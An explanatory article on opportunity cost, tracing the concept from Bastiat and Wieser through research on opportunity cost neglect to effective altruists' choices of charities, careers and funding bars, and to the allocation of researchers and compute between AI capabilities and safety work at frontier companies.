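# Opportunity cost in effective altruism and AI strategy

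## What opportunity cost is and why people overlook it

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best feasible alternative that the choice rules out. Someone who goes to a concert pays for the ticket and also gives up the best other use of the evening. Economists developed the idea to explain prices and production. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with the time and money they have, now rely on it to compare charities and careers. People who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance also rely on it in their arguments.

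### From a broken window to a theory of cost

The best-known illustration comes from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850), in which a shopkeeper's son breaks a pane of glass. Onlookers console the father by saying that such accidents keep glaziers in work. The repair costs six francs, and Bastiat grants that the glazier gains them. But if the window had not broken, the father would have spent the six francs on something else, perhaps a new pair of shoes or a book. The shoemaker loses the trade that the glazier gains, so industry as a whole neither gains nor loses. The father is worse off, because he has only a window when he could have had both the window and the shoes.

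People see the glazier at work but not the shoemaker who went without an order. Bastiat thought this difference in visibility explained a good deal of bad economic policy. His argument assumes that the father would otherwise have spent the six francs. If he would have left them in a drawer, the glazier's gain would not have come at the shoemaker's expense, although the father would still have been six francs poorer.

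Bastiat had no name for the forgone shoes. Barbieri and Lourenço Filho (2023), who reconstructed an 1890s dispute over the nature of cost, trace the term "opportunity cost" to "Pain-Cost and Opportunity-Cost", a January 1894 article by David Green of Johns Hopkins University. Joseph Schumpeter, the historian of economic thought, also credited Green with the term, though some reference works say the Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser coined it in 1914. The theory behind the term was mostly Wieser's. He had worked out much of it in an 1876 paper and developed it in the book *Natural Value* (1889). On this account, the cost of using coal, iron or labor is what they would have produced in a sensible use elsewhere.

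Green was arguing against Silas MacVane of Harvard, who held that the true cost of a thing was the labor and waiting that went into it. Green replied that a scientist might earn a fee for a class and spend it on hiring a domestic worker. The same sum would then pay for two very different amounts of discomfort, so discomfort cannot set the rate of exchange. Green argued that people insist on recovering the value of the opportunity they gave up, so a worker who could earn $200 elsewhere on the same terms will not work for $100. MacVane had complained that a cost of the Austrian kind "might have been, but is not". Green accepted the description but denied that it was an objection, because forgone opportunities govern real prices. In the extracts in Conversable Economist's *Dissecting the Concept of Opportunity Cost* (2016), Green also applies the principle to capital, mineral deposits and farmland,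 and specifies that the sacrifice is "the most advantageous opportunity" forgone.

### What counts as the cost

An opportunity cost arises only when a resource is scarce and using it one way prevents using it another. Reading a recipe online doesn't stop anyone else from reading it, but it does take up the reader's time. The opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative alone. Someone who works late could have spent the evening on a film, a dinner or a book, but gives up only the one they would have valued most, because they had time for only one. Adding up the value of every rejected option would overstate the opportunity cost.

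Comparing a choice with the wrong alternative can also mislead, as Jones (2020) showed in *What is Opportunity Cost*. Jones's preferred rule is to accept an option only if it is worth at least as much as the best alternative. If three options are worth 10, 8 and 3, only the option worth 10 passes. If the comparison is always with the option worth 3, the options worth 10 and 8 both pass and the rule no longer picks out the better one, so a project can beat a mediocre benchmark and still be a poor use of money.

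Economists also disagree about whether the cost is the thing forgone or its value. Michael Parkin, whose argument Conversable Economist summarizes, holds that it is the thing. In his view, the shopkeeper's cost is a pair of shoes, and attaching a value to them adds a step that people may dispute. His critics replied that value puts unlike things into the same units. The critics have the better case for anyone choosing between, say, a vaccine and a school, because nobody can judge from a list of forgone vaccines alone whether the school was worth it. However, their approach requires somebody to supply the values.

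Many resources can be divided, and then the problem is how much to give each use. A gardener, for example, might have five hours to split between two flower beds. Successive hours are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the gardener in the first bed, and 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 in the second. The best plan uses the five most valuable hours, three in the first bed and two in the second, for a total of 37. Spending all five in the first bed would bring only 30.

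Under the best plan, the last hour is worth 6 in either bed. Eugen Böhm-Bawerk, Wieser's ally in the dispute with MacVane, regarded this levelling as a universal law of economic life. If the last small unit of a resource were worth more in one use than in another, moving a unit across would raise the total, so the original division could not have been the best. If each use *i* returns *fᵢ(xᵢ)* on an amount *xᵢ*, and the amounts add up to a fixed supply, then at the best division the marginal return *fᵢ′(xᵢ)* equals the same number, λ, in every use that receives anything. That number is the opportunity cost of a unit, because giving one more unit to any use takes a unit worth λ from another. With whole hours instead of very small units, the equality is only approximate.

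Marginal value, the value that one more unit adds, is easy to confuse with average value. The gardener's hours are worth an average of 8 in the first bed and 6.5 in the second. Someone who went by the averages would spend a sixth hour on the first bed, where it would add 4, instead of on the second, where it would add 5.

The rule also depends on diminishing returns. A well yields nothing until the digger reaches water, so the early hours of digging look worthless at the margin even when the finished well would be worth more than both flower beds. For projects like this, one has to compare whole plans.

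### A question about concert tickets

Ferraro and Taylor (2005), in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One*, gave a textbook problem to 199 people at the main annual meeting of American economists. About a third were students, and most of the rest held doctorates. In the problem, a person has won a free Eric Clapton ticket with no resale value. Bob Dylan is playing the same night, and seeing him is the person's next-best option. A Dylan ticket costs $40, and the person would pay up to $50 to see him on any given day. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton?

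| Answer | Share choosing it | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25.1% | The Clapton ticket is free |
| $10 | 21.6% | Dylan is worth $50, but going would have cost $40 |
| $40 | 25.6% | The price of the Dylan ticket |
| $50 | 27.6% | The full benefit of seeing Dylan |

Ferraro and Taylor's answer is $10, the net benefit that the concertgoer gives up. Respondents chose it less often than any of the other three options, and slightly less often than they would have by guessing at random. Teaching experience made almost no difference, as only 22.5% of those who had taught introductory economics got it right. When Ferraro and Taylor gave the same question to 358 undergraduates at the start of a course, 7.4% of those who had studied some economics before answered correctly, compared with 17.2% of those who had not.

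In a reply subtitled *A Dismal Performance or an Arbitrary Concept?*, Potter and Sanders (2012) argued that each of the four answers is defensible under some way of accounting for opportunity cost, including one they derived from Ferraro and Taylor's own definition. They concluded that the survey did not measure understanding. Jones, who counts at least eight possible definitions in circulation, agrees that the concept is too vague as usually taught, but thinks it should be defined as the net value of the best rejected alternative.

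The answer of $50 differs from the answer of $10 only in how it accounts for the $40 saved. Let *v* be the dollar value the concertgoer places on seeing Clapton. On the net reading, the cost is $10, so Clapton is the right choice if *v* is at least $10. On the gross reading, the cost is $50, but the $40 the concertgoer keeps counts as a benefit of choosing Clapton, so the test is whether *v* + $40 is at least $50. The two tests always agree. The gross reading leads to a mistake only if someone counts the full $50 as a cost and leaves out the $40 benefit.

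Ferraro and Taylor had also tried a version without the disputed term. They asked 34 economists for the minimum value one would have to place on seeing Clapton to choose that concert. Fifteen (44%) answered correctly. This marked improvement supports Potter and Sanders, but more than half of this small group of trained economists still got the arithmetic wrong, and disagreement over the term's definition can't explain their errors.

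### A cost that nobody observes

The concert problem is easier than most real choices because the value of the Dylan concert is given. In *Cost and Choice* (1969), the American economist James Buchanan argues that the cost that influences a decision is the chooser's own estimate, at the moment of choosing, of the enjoyment the rejected option would have brought. Nobody can check this estimate afterwards by observation, because the rejected option never happens. Market prices can stand in for it, but reliably only when markets have settled into full competitive equilibrium and people care only about the money.

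Buchanan concluded from this that no outsider can measure another person's opportunity cost. That follows if the cost is a private experience, such as the enjoyment of a forgone concert. It is less convincing when the forgone benefit is preventing cases of malaria, because an outsider can learn a good deal from evidence in other places about what the money would have done. In both cases, though, any figure for an opportunity cost is a prediction of what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

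Buchanan also distinguishes the cost that influences a choice, which can fall only on the person choosing, from the cost that results from it, which can fall on anyone. This distinction matters when people choose on behalf of others. When a donor funds one clinic and not another, the second clinic's patients bear the loss, but it affects the decision only to the extent that the donor imagines it.

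### The evidence for neglect

Bastiat supposed that people overlook what they do not see. Psychologists call this tendency opportunity cost neglect, or deciding without considering what else the same resource could do. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) devised the standard test in *Opportunity cost neglect*. Participants read about a DVD on special offer at $14.99 and said whether they would buy it. One group was given the alternative of not buying it, while the other was also reminded that not buying would leave the money for other purchases. This reminder adds no information, so people who had already considered other uses of the money should answer the same way with or without it. However, 75% of the first group said they would buy the DVD, compared with 55% of the second. In another of their studies, the reminder cut the share of buyers from 73% to 37%.

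Later experiments mostly found the same effect, but it was smaller. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, pooled 39 published and unpublished experiments with 12,093 participants. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.22, meaning that the groups differed by 0.22 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, and the effects in the 2009 experiments were between 0.45 and 0.85. With an effect of 0.22, if half of people would buy something without a reminder, about 40% would buy it with one.

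Even this estimate may be somewhat high. Maguire and colleagues found signs that studies with null or contrary results had gone unpublished, and the 2009 experiments differed markedly from all the others. When those experiments were excluded, the signs of missing studies disappeared and the effect fell to 0.16, which would lower the share of buyers from half to about 43%. The effect remained statistically significant. They suspect that the early samples were too small, which tends to inflate published effects.

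Several scholars had suggested that poor people would consider opportunity costs without prompting because they face trade-offs all the time. Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*, tested this idea in five experiments with 2,325 people and prices from $8.50 to $249.99, and found no support for it. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, studied decisions about government spending with 957 participants, drawn from the Swedish public and international experts on setting priorities in health care. Reminding participants that the money could go to other programs made them six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health program. Other policy experiments have found effects ranging from none, in an unpublished study of health-care rationing, to large, in a study of criminal punishment.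 For charitable giving, Maguire and colleagues had only one study, which found a difference of under four points.

The experiments show that a modest share of people, when making a quick decision about an ordinary purchase, do not think of other uses for the money until somebody mentions them. They are a weaker guide to choosing a career or spending a foundation's budget, because nearly all the choices were hypothetical and more than half of the experiments concerned consumer goods. The effect was larger at prices between $500 and $1,000, but all the experiments in that range were by Frederick and colleagues, so something other than price may explain the difference.

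It is unclear whether deliberation makes people less likely to overlook opportunity costs. A person who weighs a job offer for a month will probably think of other jobs, while a survey respondent looking at a DVD has little reason to think of alternatives. But Frederick and colleagues reported that reminders still lowered purchases under conditions that encouraged mental effort. People can also make the opposite error. Maguire and colleagues cite an argument by Weiss and Kivetz that people choosing under external constraints overestimate what they are giving up, because they give losses extra weight.

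A drop in purchases does not prove that the buyers were wrong. Some people may have taken the reminder as a hint that not buying was the sensible answer, and the DVD may have been the best use of the $14.99. A shopper knows roughly what fifteen dollars will buy, but someone deciding on a year of work or a million-dollar grant may remember that there are alternatives and still have little idea what the best one is worth.

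## Choosing a charity, a cause and a career

### A guide dog or two thousand operations

A donor who forgets the other uses of their money can lose far more than a shopper who forgets the other uses of $15, because most things sold at that price are worth about the same. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord imagined a $40,000 budget for fighting blindness. Training a guide dog and its user in the United States costs about that much. Surgery for trachoma, an eye infection found in poor parts of Africa, costs less than $20 per patient cured. At these prices, the budget could help one person live with blindness or cure more than 2,000 people of it. A donor who values everyone equally and chooses the dog would lose about 99.95% of the good the money could have done.

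The operation, however, prevents blindness rather than curing it. Trachoma turns the eyelashes inward until they scrape the eye, and surgery stops the scraping before the damage becomes permanent. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had already explained in *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) why each operation does not necessarily prevent a case of blindness. Some patients would never have gone blind, and the condition returns in as many as 40 to 60%. If an operation costs $20 to $60, half of patients relapse and half would otherwise have lost their sight, then preventing one case costs $80 to $240. If only 5% would have lost their sight, it can cost well over $1,000.

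The philosopher Peter Singer repeated the comparison in a 2013 TED talk, and *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, a 2017 forum post, challenged it. Singer replied in the comments that "curing" should have been "preventing", and that the point would be just as strong if one guide dog cost as much as preventing 400 cases, or even 40. An infectious disease doctor, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, defended a figure of about $100 per case, which gives 400. GiveWell roughly estimated at the time that cataract surgery, which does restore sight, cost $1,000 per case, which gives 40. These corrections shrink Ord's ratio by a factor of five to fifty, but the same money still helps far more people through surgery than through guide dogs.

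Effective altruists have mostly stopped using the guide dog example. Kaufman (2023), in *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention*, points out that nobody had produced a high-quality evaluation of a charity doing eye surgery, so a listener who asked where to donate would get no good answer. This is a better objection than the one about arithmetic, because only a feasible alternative can be the opportunity cost. Kaufman prefers comparisons with charities that have strong evidence behind them, such as those that distribute malaria bednets and save a life for around $5,000. At that price, the money spent on one guide dog could save about eight lives.

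Ord's wider case rests on a list of 108 health programs from a compendium that measured their benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). These count years lost to early death plus years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. The programs ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5, so moving money from the median program to the best would multiply its effect by 60. GiveWell had found major errors in the same compendium in 2011, and the highest figures in any list of uncertain estimates tend to be too high. Ord noted that even if the best programs were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, a 150-fold gap would remain between the extremes.

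### The funding bar as a price

Few donors can compare a grant with every other use of the money. Large funders simplify the problem with a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which they will still make a grant. Open Philanthropy (2022), now called Coefficient Giving, described how a funder with perfect information would set the bar. The funder would rank every possible grant by the good it does per dollar, fund them from the top until the money ran out, and set the bar at the cost-effectiveness of the last grant. That number is the opportunity cost of a dollar, the λ in the example of the gardener's flower beds.

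The alternatives to a grant today include grants in later years. If investments return 7% a year, $1 million grows to about $2 million in a decade, so a $1 million grant today has to do as much good as a $2 million grant ten years from now to justify not waiting.

GiveWell (2026) expresses its bar as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to people in poverty, counting only the extra goods and services they consume. This benchmark yields about 0.003 units of value per dollar, where one unit is a doubling of consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day. As of May 2026 the bar is six times the benchmark, or 6x, so a $1 million grant at the bar produces about 18,000 units. A $1 million grant at 5x would produce about 15,000 units, five times what the benchmark achieves, but it would still be a mistake because the same money could have produced 18,000.

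The bar moves mainly with the amount of money available. Before 2021 it was typically 8x, according to GiveWell's *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021). That year donations grew faster than the staff could find programs, and GiveWell began considering grants at 5x to 8x. It still held back about $110 million for the following year, and Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (2021) reported a backlash. In 2022, GiveWell had more good programs than it expected to have money for, so it planned to raise the bar from 6x to 10x. The bar was 8x in November 2025 and fell to 6x in 2026. GiveWell estimated in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that the latest cut might lead to about $90 million in additional grants that year. The same 7x program fell below the bar in December and cleared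 it by May because the next best use of the money had changed.

When two funders have different bars, they can do more good by moving money from the one with the lower bar to the one with the higher bar. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder was lowering its global health bar to roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units. While GiveWell's bar was 6x, a dollar moved from Coefficient Giving's last grant to GiveWell's last grant would do about a third more good. Coefficient Giving gave closing this gap as one reason for allocating $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. In November it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledged that more funding lowers the value of the marginal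 grant.

Small donors can also use the bar to estimate what their money achieves, which is often less than a charity's figures suggest. In 2025, when the bar was 8x, the average dollar that GiveWell granted did about 16x. In August 2026 GiveWell announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for 92 million bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, also at about 16x. A donor who pays for nets that GiveWell would have bought anyway frees GiveWell's money for something else. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* (Lewars, 2026) puts the value of that alternative at about 6x. GiveWell's own grant may have freed other funders' money in the same way. GiveWell believed that half of the nets would have gone unfunded without the grant, so other funders would presumably have paid for the rest.

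GiveWell calls the estimates behind these multiples "extremely rough" and relies on other evidence, such as an organization's track record, when two programs come out close. It recently concluded that the cash transfer program on which it used to base its benchmark is three to four times as good as it had thought, so a grant that just meets a bar of 6x is only one and a half to two times as good as that program. Ord argued that different reasonable ways of calculating DALYs change the results by a factor of two at most, which hardly matters when programs differ a hundredfold. His argument supports choosing bednets over a guide dog, but it doesn't help in choosing between a grant at 5x and another at 6x.

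### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Choosing between whole causes, such as malaria and pandemic prevention, is harder because nobody has a ranked list of grants. Effective altruists instead estimate the marginal value of work on a cause from its importance (how much good solving the problem would do), its tractability (how readily extra effort solves it) and its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). The usual definitions make the three factors multiply:

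good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on one disease, and solving 1% of it would avert 10,000 DALYs. If a 1% increase in resources solves half a percent of the disease, an extra $1 million averts 5,000 DALYs. A second disease is five times as important and equally tractable, but the world spends $2 billion a year on it. An extra $1 million there is only a 0.05% increase and averts 1,250 DALYs. Spending the money on the second disease therefore has an opportunity cost of 5,000 DALYs averted, four times the good it would do.

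Neglectedness matters here because people tend to take the best opportunities first, which leads to diminishing returns. The example builds this in by holding tractability constant, which assumes that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Some problems instead behave like the unfinished well, and others attract little money because experts have good reason to think them hopeless. The formula also fails for causes that receive almost no money. Adding $1 million to $10,000 is a 10,000% increase, which is too large to multiply by a tractability estimated from small changes.

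Comparing causes also requires a common unit. DALYs can be used to compare two diseases, but a donor choosing between malaria and farmed animal welfare has to decide how much each kind of benefit counts. Even within global health, GiveWell must weigh raising someone's income against preventing a death. Two donors who weigh these benefits differently can agree on every fact about a grant and still disagree about its opportunity cost.

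### A surgeon's hundred lives

People choosing a career commit years of their own work, and someone else may do the job if they turn it down. In 2015, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, in which Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, looked back on its early teaching. The article includes the standard example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 lives. But if the surgeon had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and many of those patients would have lived anyway. The surgeon's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, is therefore less than 100 lives.

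Suppose Ana can work as a surgeon at a city hospital or run a malaria program. Ben is the city hospital's second choice. If Ana takes the surgical post, Ben goes to a rural hospital, which would otherwise hire Carl. Dana will run the malaria program if Ana doesn't. Carl and Dana save no lives if they don't get these jobs.

| Post | Lives saved if Ana becomes a surgeon | Lives saved if Ana runs the malaria program |
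|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 100 (Ana) | 90 (Ben) |
| Rural hospital | 80 (Ben) | 65 (Carl) |
| Malaria program | 40 (Dana) | 60 (Ana) |
| Total | 220 | 215 |

Ana's direct impact is 100 lives as a surgeon and 60 at the malaria program. But she saves only 10 more lives than Ben would have at the city hospital, and 20 more than Dana would have at the malaria program, so the malaria program looks better after subtracting what her replacement would have achieved. If Ana becomes a surgeon, though, Ben works at the rural hospital instead, where he saves 15 more lives than Carl would have. Including those, Ana adds 25 lives by becoming a surgeon and 20 by running the malaria program, so surgery is slightly better.

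Adjusting for replaceability means subtracting what Ben would have done in Ana's job, while adjusting for opportunity cost means subtracting what Ana would have done elsewhere. The opportunity cost of surgery is the 20 lives that she would have added at the malaria program, a figure already adjusted for Dana. Job 1 beats job 2 if *D₁ − R₁ + E₁* is greater than *D₂ − R₂ + E₂*, where *D* is direct impact, *R* is what the replacement would have achieved in the post, and *E* is the extra good that follows when the displaced candidate goes elsewhere. The opportunity cost of job 1 is all of *D₂ − R₂ + E₂*. Subtracting only *R₁* leaves out the other job, and a comparison of *D₁* with *D₂* doesn't account for what other people would do.

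The chain of displaced candidates can be longer than this. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a software developer who joins Charity A, which frees the runner-up to join Charity B, whose own runner-up goes to Charity C. All three charities end up with a better developer, even if the first two candidates were almost equally good. Comparing a new hire only with the runner-up misses this effect, because a skilled person who enters a field adds to its total supply of talent.

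### The 2015 retraction

In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes told people simply to compare themselves with whoever would have taken the job instead, and suggested that direct impact was typically close to zero. In his article, Todd withdrew this advice and described two ways people had misused it. Some took arguably harmful jobs, for instance in parts of finance, to donate or build skills, and reasoned that the harm did not count because someone else would do it anyway. Others avoided jobs at effective nonprofits because they assumed an equally good candidate would fill the post.

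Todd replied that the argument shows that counterfactual impact is smaller than direct impact but not how much smaller, and that half of a large benefit is still large. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. The person who gets the offer was probably the best candidate, and organizations often say that the runner-up would have been a much worse fit. The runner-up is also free to do good elsewhere, with further effects that are hard to trace. In Ana's case, if the city hospital would have left the post empty, *R₁* would fall from 90 to zero. Because reliable figures for any of this are rare, Todd suggested asking employers what they would do if they could not hire you.

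Todd added that a harmful job can be wrong to take even if someone else would otherwise fill it, so estimates of replaceability can't settle the moral question. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. Most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid harming a person even when someone else would do the same harm anyway. Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes matter, also have reasons to be wary, since a harmful job can damage the worker's character and reputation and encourage others to follow. This point matters for the later dispute over jobs at AI companies, where people on both sides appeal to replaceability.

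Todd apologized on behalf of 80,000 Hours for presenting the idea too simply and taking too long to correct it. He worried that it had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. He still defended the distinction between direct and counterfactual impact, and kept a limited argument for earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Few people give away 30% of their income, so whoever would otherwise have taken the job probably wouldn't have donated the money.

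*Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, 80,000 Hours' current guidance, still recommends comparing an action with what would have happened otherwise. It steers readers toward neglected problems and jobs that suit them unusually well. Taking a job can sometimes be worthwhile even if one would do it no better than the runner-up, it argues, because the runner-up is then free to do something else. Its fundraising example is less convincing. It argues that £1,000 raised for one charity would probably have gone to another, because total giving stays roughly constant as a share of the economy. But a stable total could also depend on fundraisers continuing to ask, so it does not show where any particular £1,000 would have gone.

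### Dividing the credit

The sum of people's counterfactual impacts can differ from the good they do together. For example, a vaccination campaign might need $1 million from each of two donors, saving 300 lives if both give and none if either refuses. If both give, each donor's counterfactual impact is 300 lives, because nobody would have been saved without that donor. These impacts add up to 600 lives, twice the number the campaign saved.

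This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose each donor could instead save 200 lives with the same $1 million elsewhere. Each expects the other to pay for the campaign, compares the campaign's 300 lives with the 200 elsewhere, and gives to the campaign. Together they save 300 lives when they could have saved 400.

Some effective altruists propose using Shapley values as a remedy. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the gains from cooperation. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join. In the vaccination campaign, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 300 lives. Each donor is first in one order and second in the other, so each receives credit for 150 lives, and the shares now add up to 300. Because 150 is less than the 200 lives each could save elsewhere, both donors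 spend their money elsewhere.

Shapley values also help when either donor would have paid for everything. If $1 million saves 300 lives and each donor would give it if the other declined, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the donation saved 300 people. Shapley values again credit each donor with 150 lives.

But the same calculation can lead to the wrong choice. If the first donor has already sent $1 million to the vaccination campaign and cannot get it back, the second donor can save either 300 lives by joining the campaign or 200 by giving elsewhere. A donor who went by Shapley values would choose the 200, because their share of the 300 is only 150. The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If a health ministry whose clinics are essential to the campaign is included, each share falls to 100, although the campaign saves the same number of lives.

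Defenders of counterfactual reasoning conclude that the two donors erred by treating each other's decision as fixed when they could have talked. On this view, they should have compared their joint options, 300 lives against 400, which doesn't require dividing credit. This seems right for choosing what to do, and it fits 80,000 Hours' advice that what matters is that more good gets done, whoever does it. Shapley values are more useful for deciding how funders should split costs. Large funders do worry about each other's reactions. Open Philanthropy committed a fixed sum to GiveWell's programs in 2022 partly to avoid creating bad incentives by displacing other donors' money.

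### How much comparison is too much

By Kaufman's rough estimate, saving a life costs $5,000, so the $50 spent on a concert ticket could have covered a hundredth of that. Other small pleasures add up in the same way over time, and a person who always chose the donation would have little money or free time left. Critics object that a morality requiring this is too demanding, and that someone who sees each evening off as a forgone donation has lost something valuable.

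Part of the reply is that the size of an opportunity cost does not settle whether anyone must avoid it. Many effective altruists set aside a fixed budget and compare options only within it. Members of Giving What We Can, which Ord founded, commit at least 10% of their income, according to Development Drums' *Giving what we can*, and can spend the rest without weighing it against donations. Comparing options also takes time and has diminishing returns. Open Philanthropy calculated in 2022 that giving GiveWell's programs $100 million more or less than the ideal amount would be only about as bad as wasting $5 million. As with the gardener's last hour, a small misallocation near the best division loses little. Once a donor has moved from guide dogs to bednets, further comparison will usually gain much less than the first did.

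The opportunity cost of a job includes the years of later work a person loses if they burn out. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* warns that jobs nobody else wants can damage a person's health, and advises asking friends and family before taking one.

None of this explains why the budget should be 10% of income rather than 11%. A strict consequentialist can ask the same question about the eleventh percent that the donor asked about the tenth, and will treat any limit as a practical way to keep people giving over a lifetime. Someone who thinks people may give extra weight to their own lives and families can stop at 10% with a clear conscience, even if they agree with the consequentialist about how many lives the next percent would save.

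## Dividing researchers and computing power between AI capabilities and safety

A frontier AI company, which builds the most capable AI models, never has as many skilled researchers or as much computing power (compute) as it could use. It can put both into research that makes its models more capable (capabilities research) or less likely to cause harm (safety research). It also needs compute to serve customers. Researchers worried about catastrophic risks from AI face a related choice, because joining such a company means giving up work on those risks elsewhere.

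### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI, to join Anthropic and help write the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He expected this work to matter more as models became more capable than people, and thought his background suited it. He also wanted to test his fairly abstract picture of AI safety in practice.

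Carlsmith took seriously the argument that the job has little marginal value because it is easy to tell an AI not to take over the world but hard to build one that obeys. If most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, improving the instructions does little to reduce it. He still thought the work was worth trying.

In a long public explanation of the move, he wrote that "a lot of my uncertainty has to do with the opportunity cost", but declined to go into detail. He added that if he ever left, the most likely reason would be that he could do better work elsewhere, rather than concerns about the ethics of working for an AI company. Without those details, readers can't check whether the job was his best option, though they can follow his case that it does good.

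Carlsmith puts at least a 10% chance on AI destroying humanity's future, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every field). In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else might build it anyway. He still judged Anthropic good on balance, because he thought its ability to study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation outweighed its part in speeding up the race. He also thought the industry would be worse without Anthropic, but noted that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. That alternative work is the opportunity cost of the whole company, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

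Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on this judgment. An employee by default strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but someone in the right role can do enough good to outweigh that. He knew safety researchers at companies he considered worse than Anthropic, and thought they were right to be there.

Another worry was that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and leaves other organizations short of staff. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real problem and accepted that he would add to it, because he thought this particular work would go notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere. He agreed to get approval for writing about his work there, but could publish on anything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He still expected informal pressure, and said he would treat losing his ability to speak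 publicly as a strong reason to leave. He also accepted shares in the company for the time being, despite the conflict of interest, partly because he could donate some of the proceeds.

### Jobs to take and jobs to refuse

The career advice charity 80,000 Hours gives its standard guidance on this choice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which it last revised substantially in August 2024. It summarizes its recommendation as "it's complicated". It favors jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of governance, which can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. Unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership, it advises against the vast majority of jobs, including those in sales, fundraising and communications, because they mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. It also rejects the excuse that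 somebody else would do a harmful job anyway, as Todd had in 2015, and points out that a more capable hire would do more harm.

The review quotes an anonymous adviser who is less worried about capabilities jobs. About 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000, while the skills gained could later help safety a great deal. But 1/6,000 of a very large harm can still be large. If the field's work put a billion lives at risk, that share would be more than 160,000 lives. 80,000 Hours was wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

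More recent advice from the charity focuses on what people already at the companies could do. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which cites works from 2026, tells them that their rare expertise and influence "may disappear soon". Its examples from OpenAI include current staff who won commitments from the company by raising concerns about its political activities. It also mentions two former employees, Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

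The strictest critics advise refusing every job at a frontier AI company. They argue that the companies mainly speed up progress toward machines nobody knows how to control, and that safety work done inside them mostly improves the next model or provides an excuse for building it. They add that a new employee who hopes to blow the whistle will get only one chance and will probably lack access to the most important information. They also cite opportunity cost, since anyone good enough to be hired for machine learning research at these companies can already do good research elsewhere, and policy work is urgent and short of people.

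Each side estimates the same three quantities: how much the new employee would add to the company's overall effect on the world, how much good the safety work itself would do, and how much good the person could do in the best outside job. Suppose all three are measured in the same arbitrary units of good and already adjusted for what would happen if someone else took the job.

| Situation | Effect of strengthening the company | The role's own safety work | Total | Best outside job | Better choice |
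|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good company | +2 | +5 | +7 | +4 | Join |
| Harmful company | −2 | +5 | +3 | +4 | Stay out |
| Harmful company, weaker outside option | −2 | +5 | +3 | +1 | Join |
| Harmful company, ineffective safety work | −2 | 0 | −2 | +1 | Stay out |

Carlsmith's view of Anthropic fits the first row, except that he has not published the figure for the outside job. His friends at worse companies belong in the third row if he is right about them, and the strictest critics think nearly everyone is in the fourth. In the second row, the job does good but taking it is still a mistake, so a positive effect isn't enough to justify taking a safety role at a harmful company.

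The critics' case against all such jobs depends most on their low estimate of the safety work's value. They do credit the companies with some landmark research, including much of the world's work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. If one more researcher could add to that work without speeding up capabilities much, whether to take such a job would depend on the person, as 80,000 Hours says it does. But some people believe that nobody may help build a technology that could kill everyone, whatever good they do in the process, and they would reject these jobs regardless of the figures in the table.

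### The promised fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it got far less than this, out of a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's investigation.

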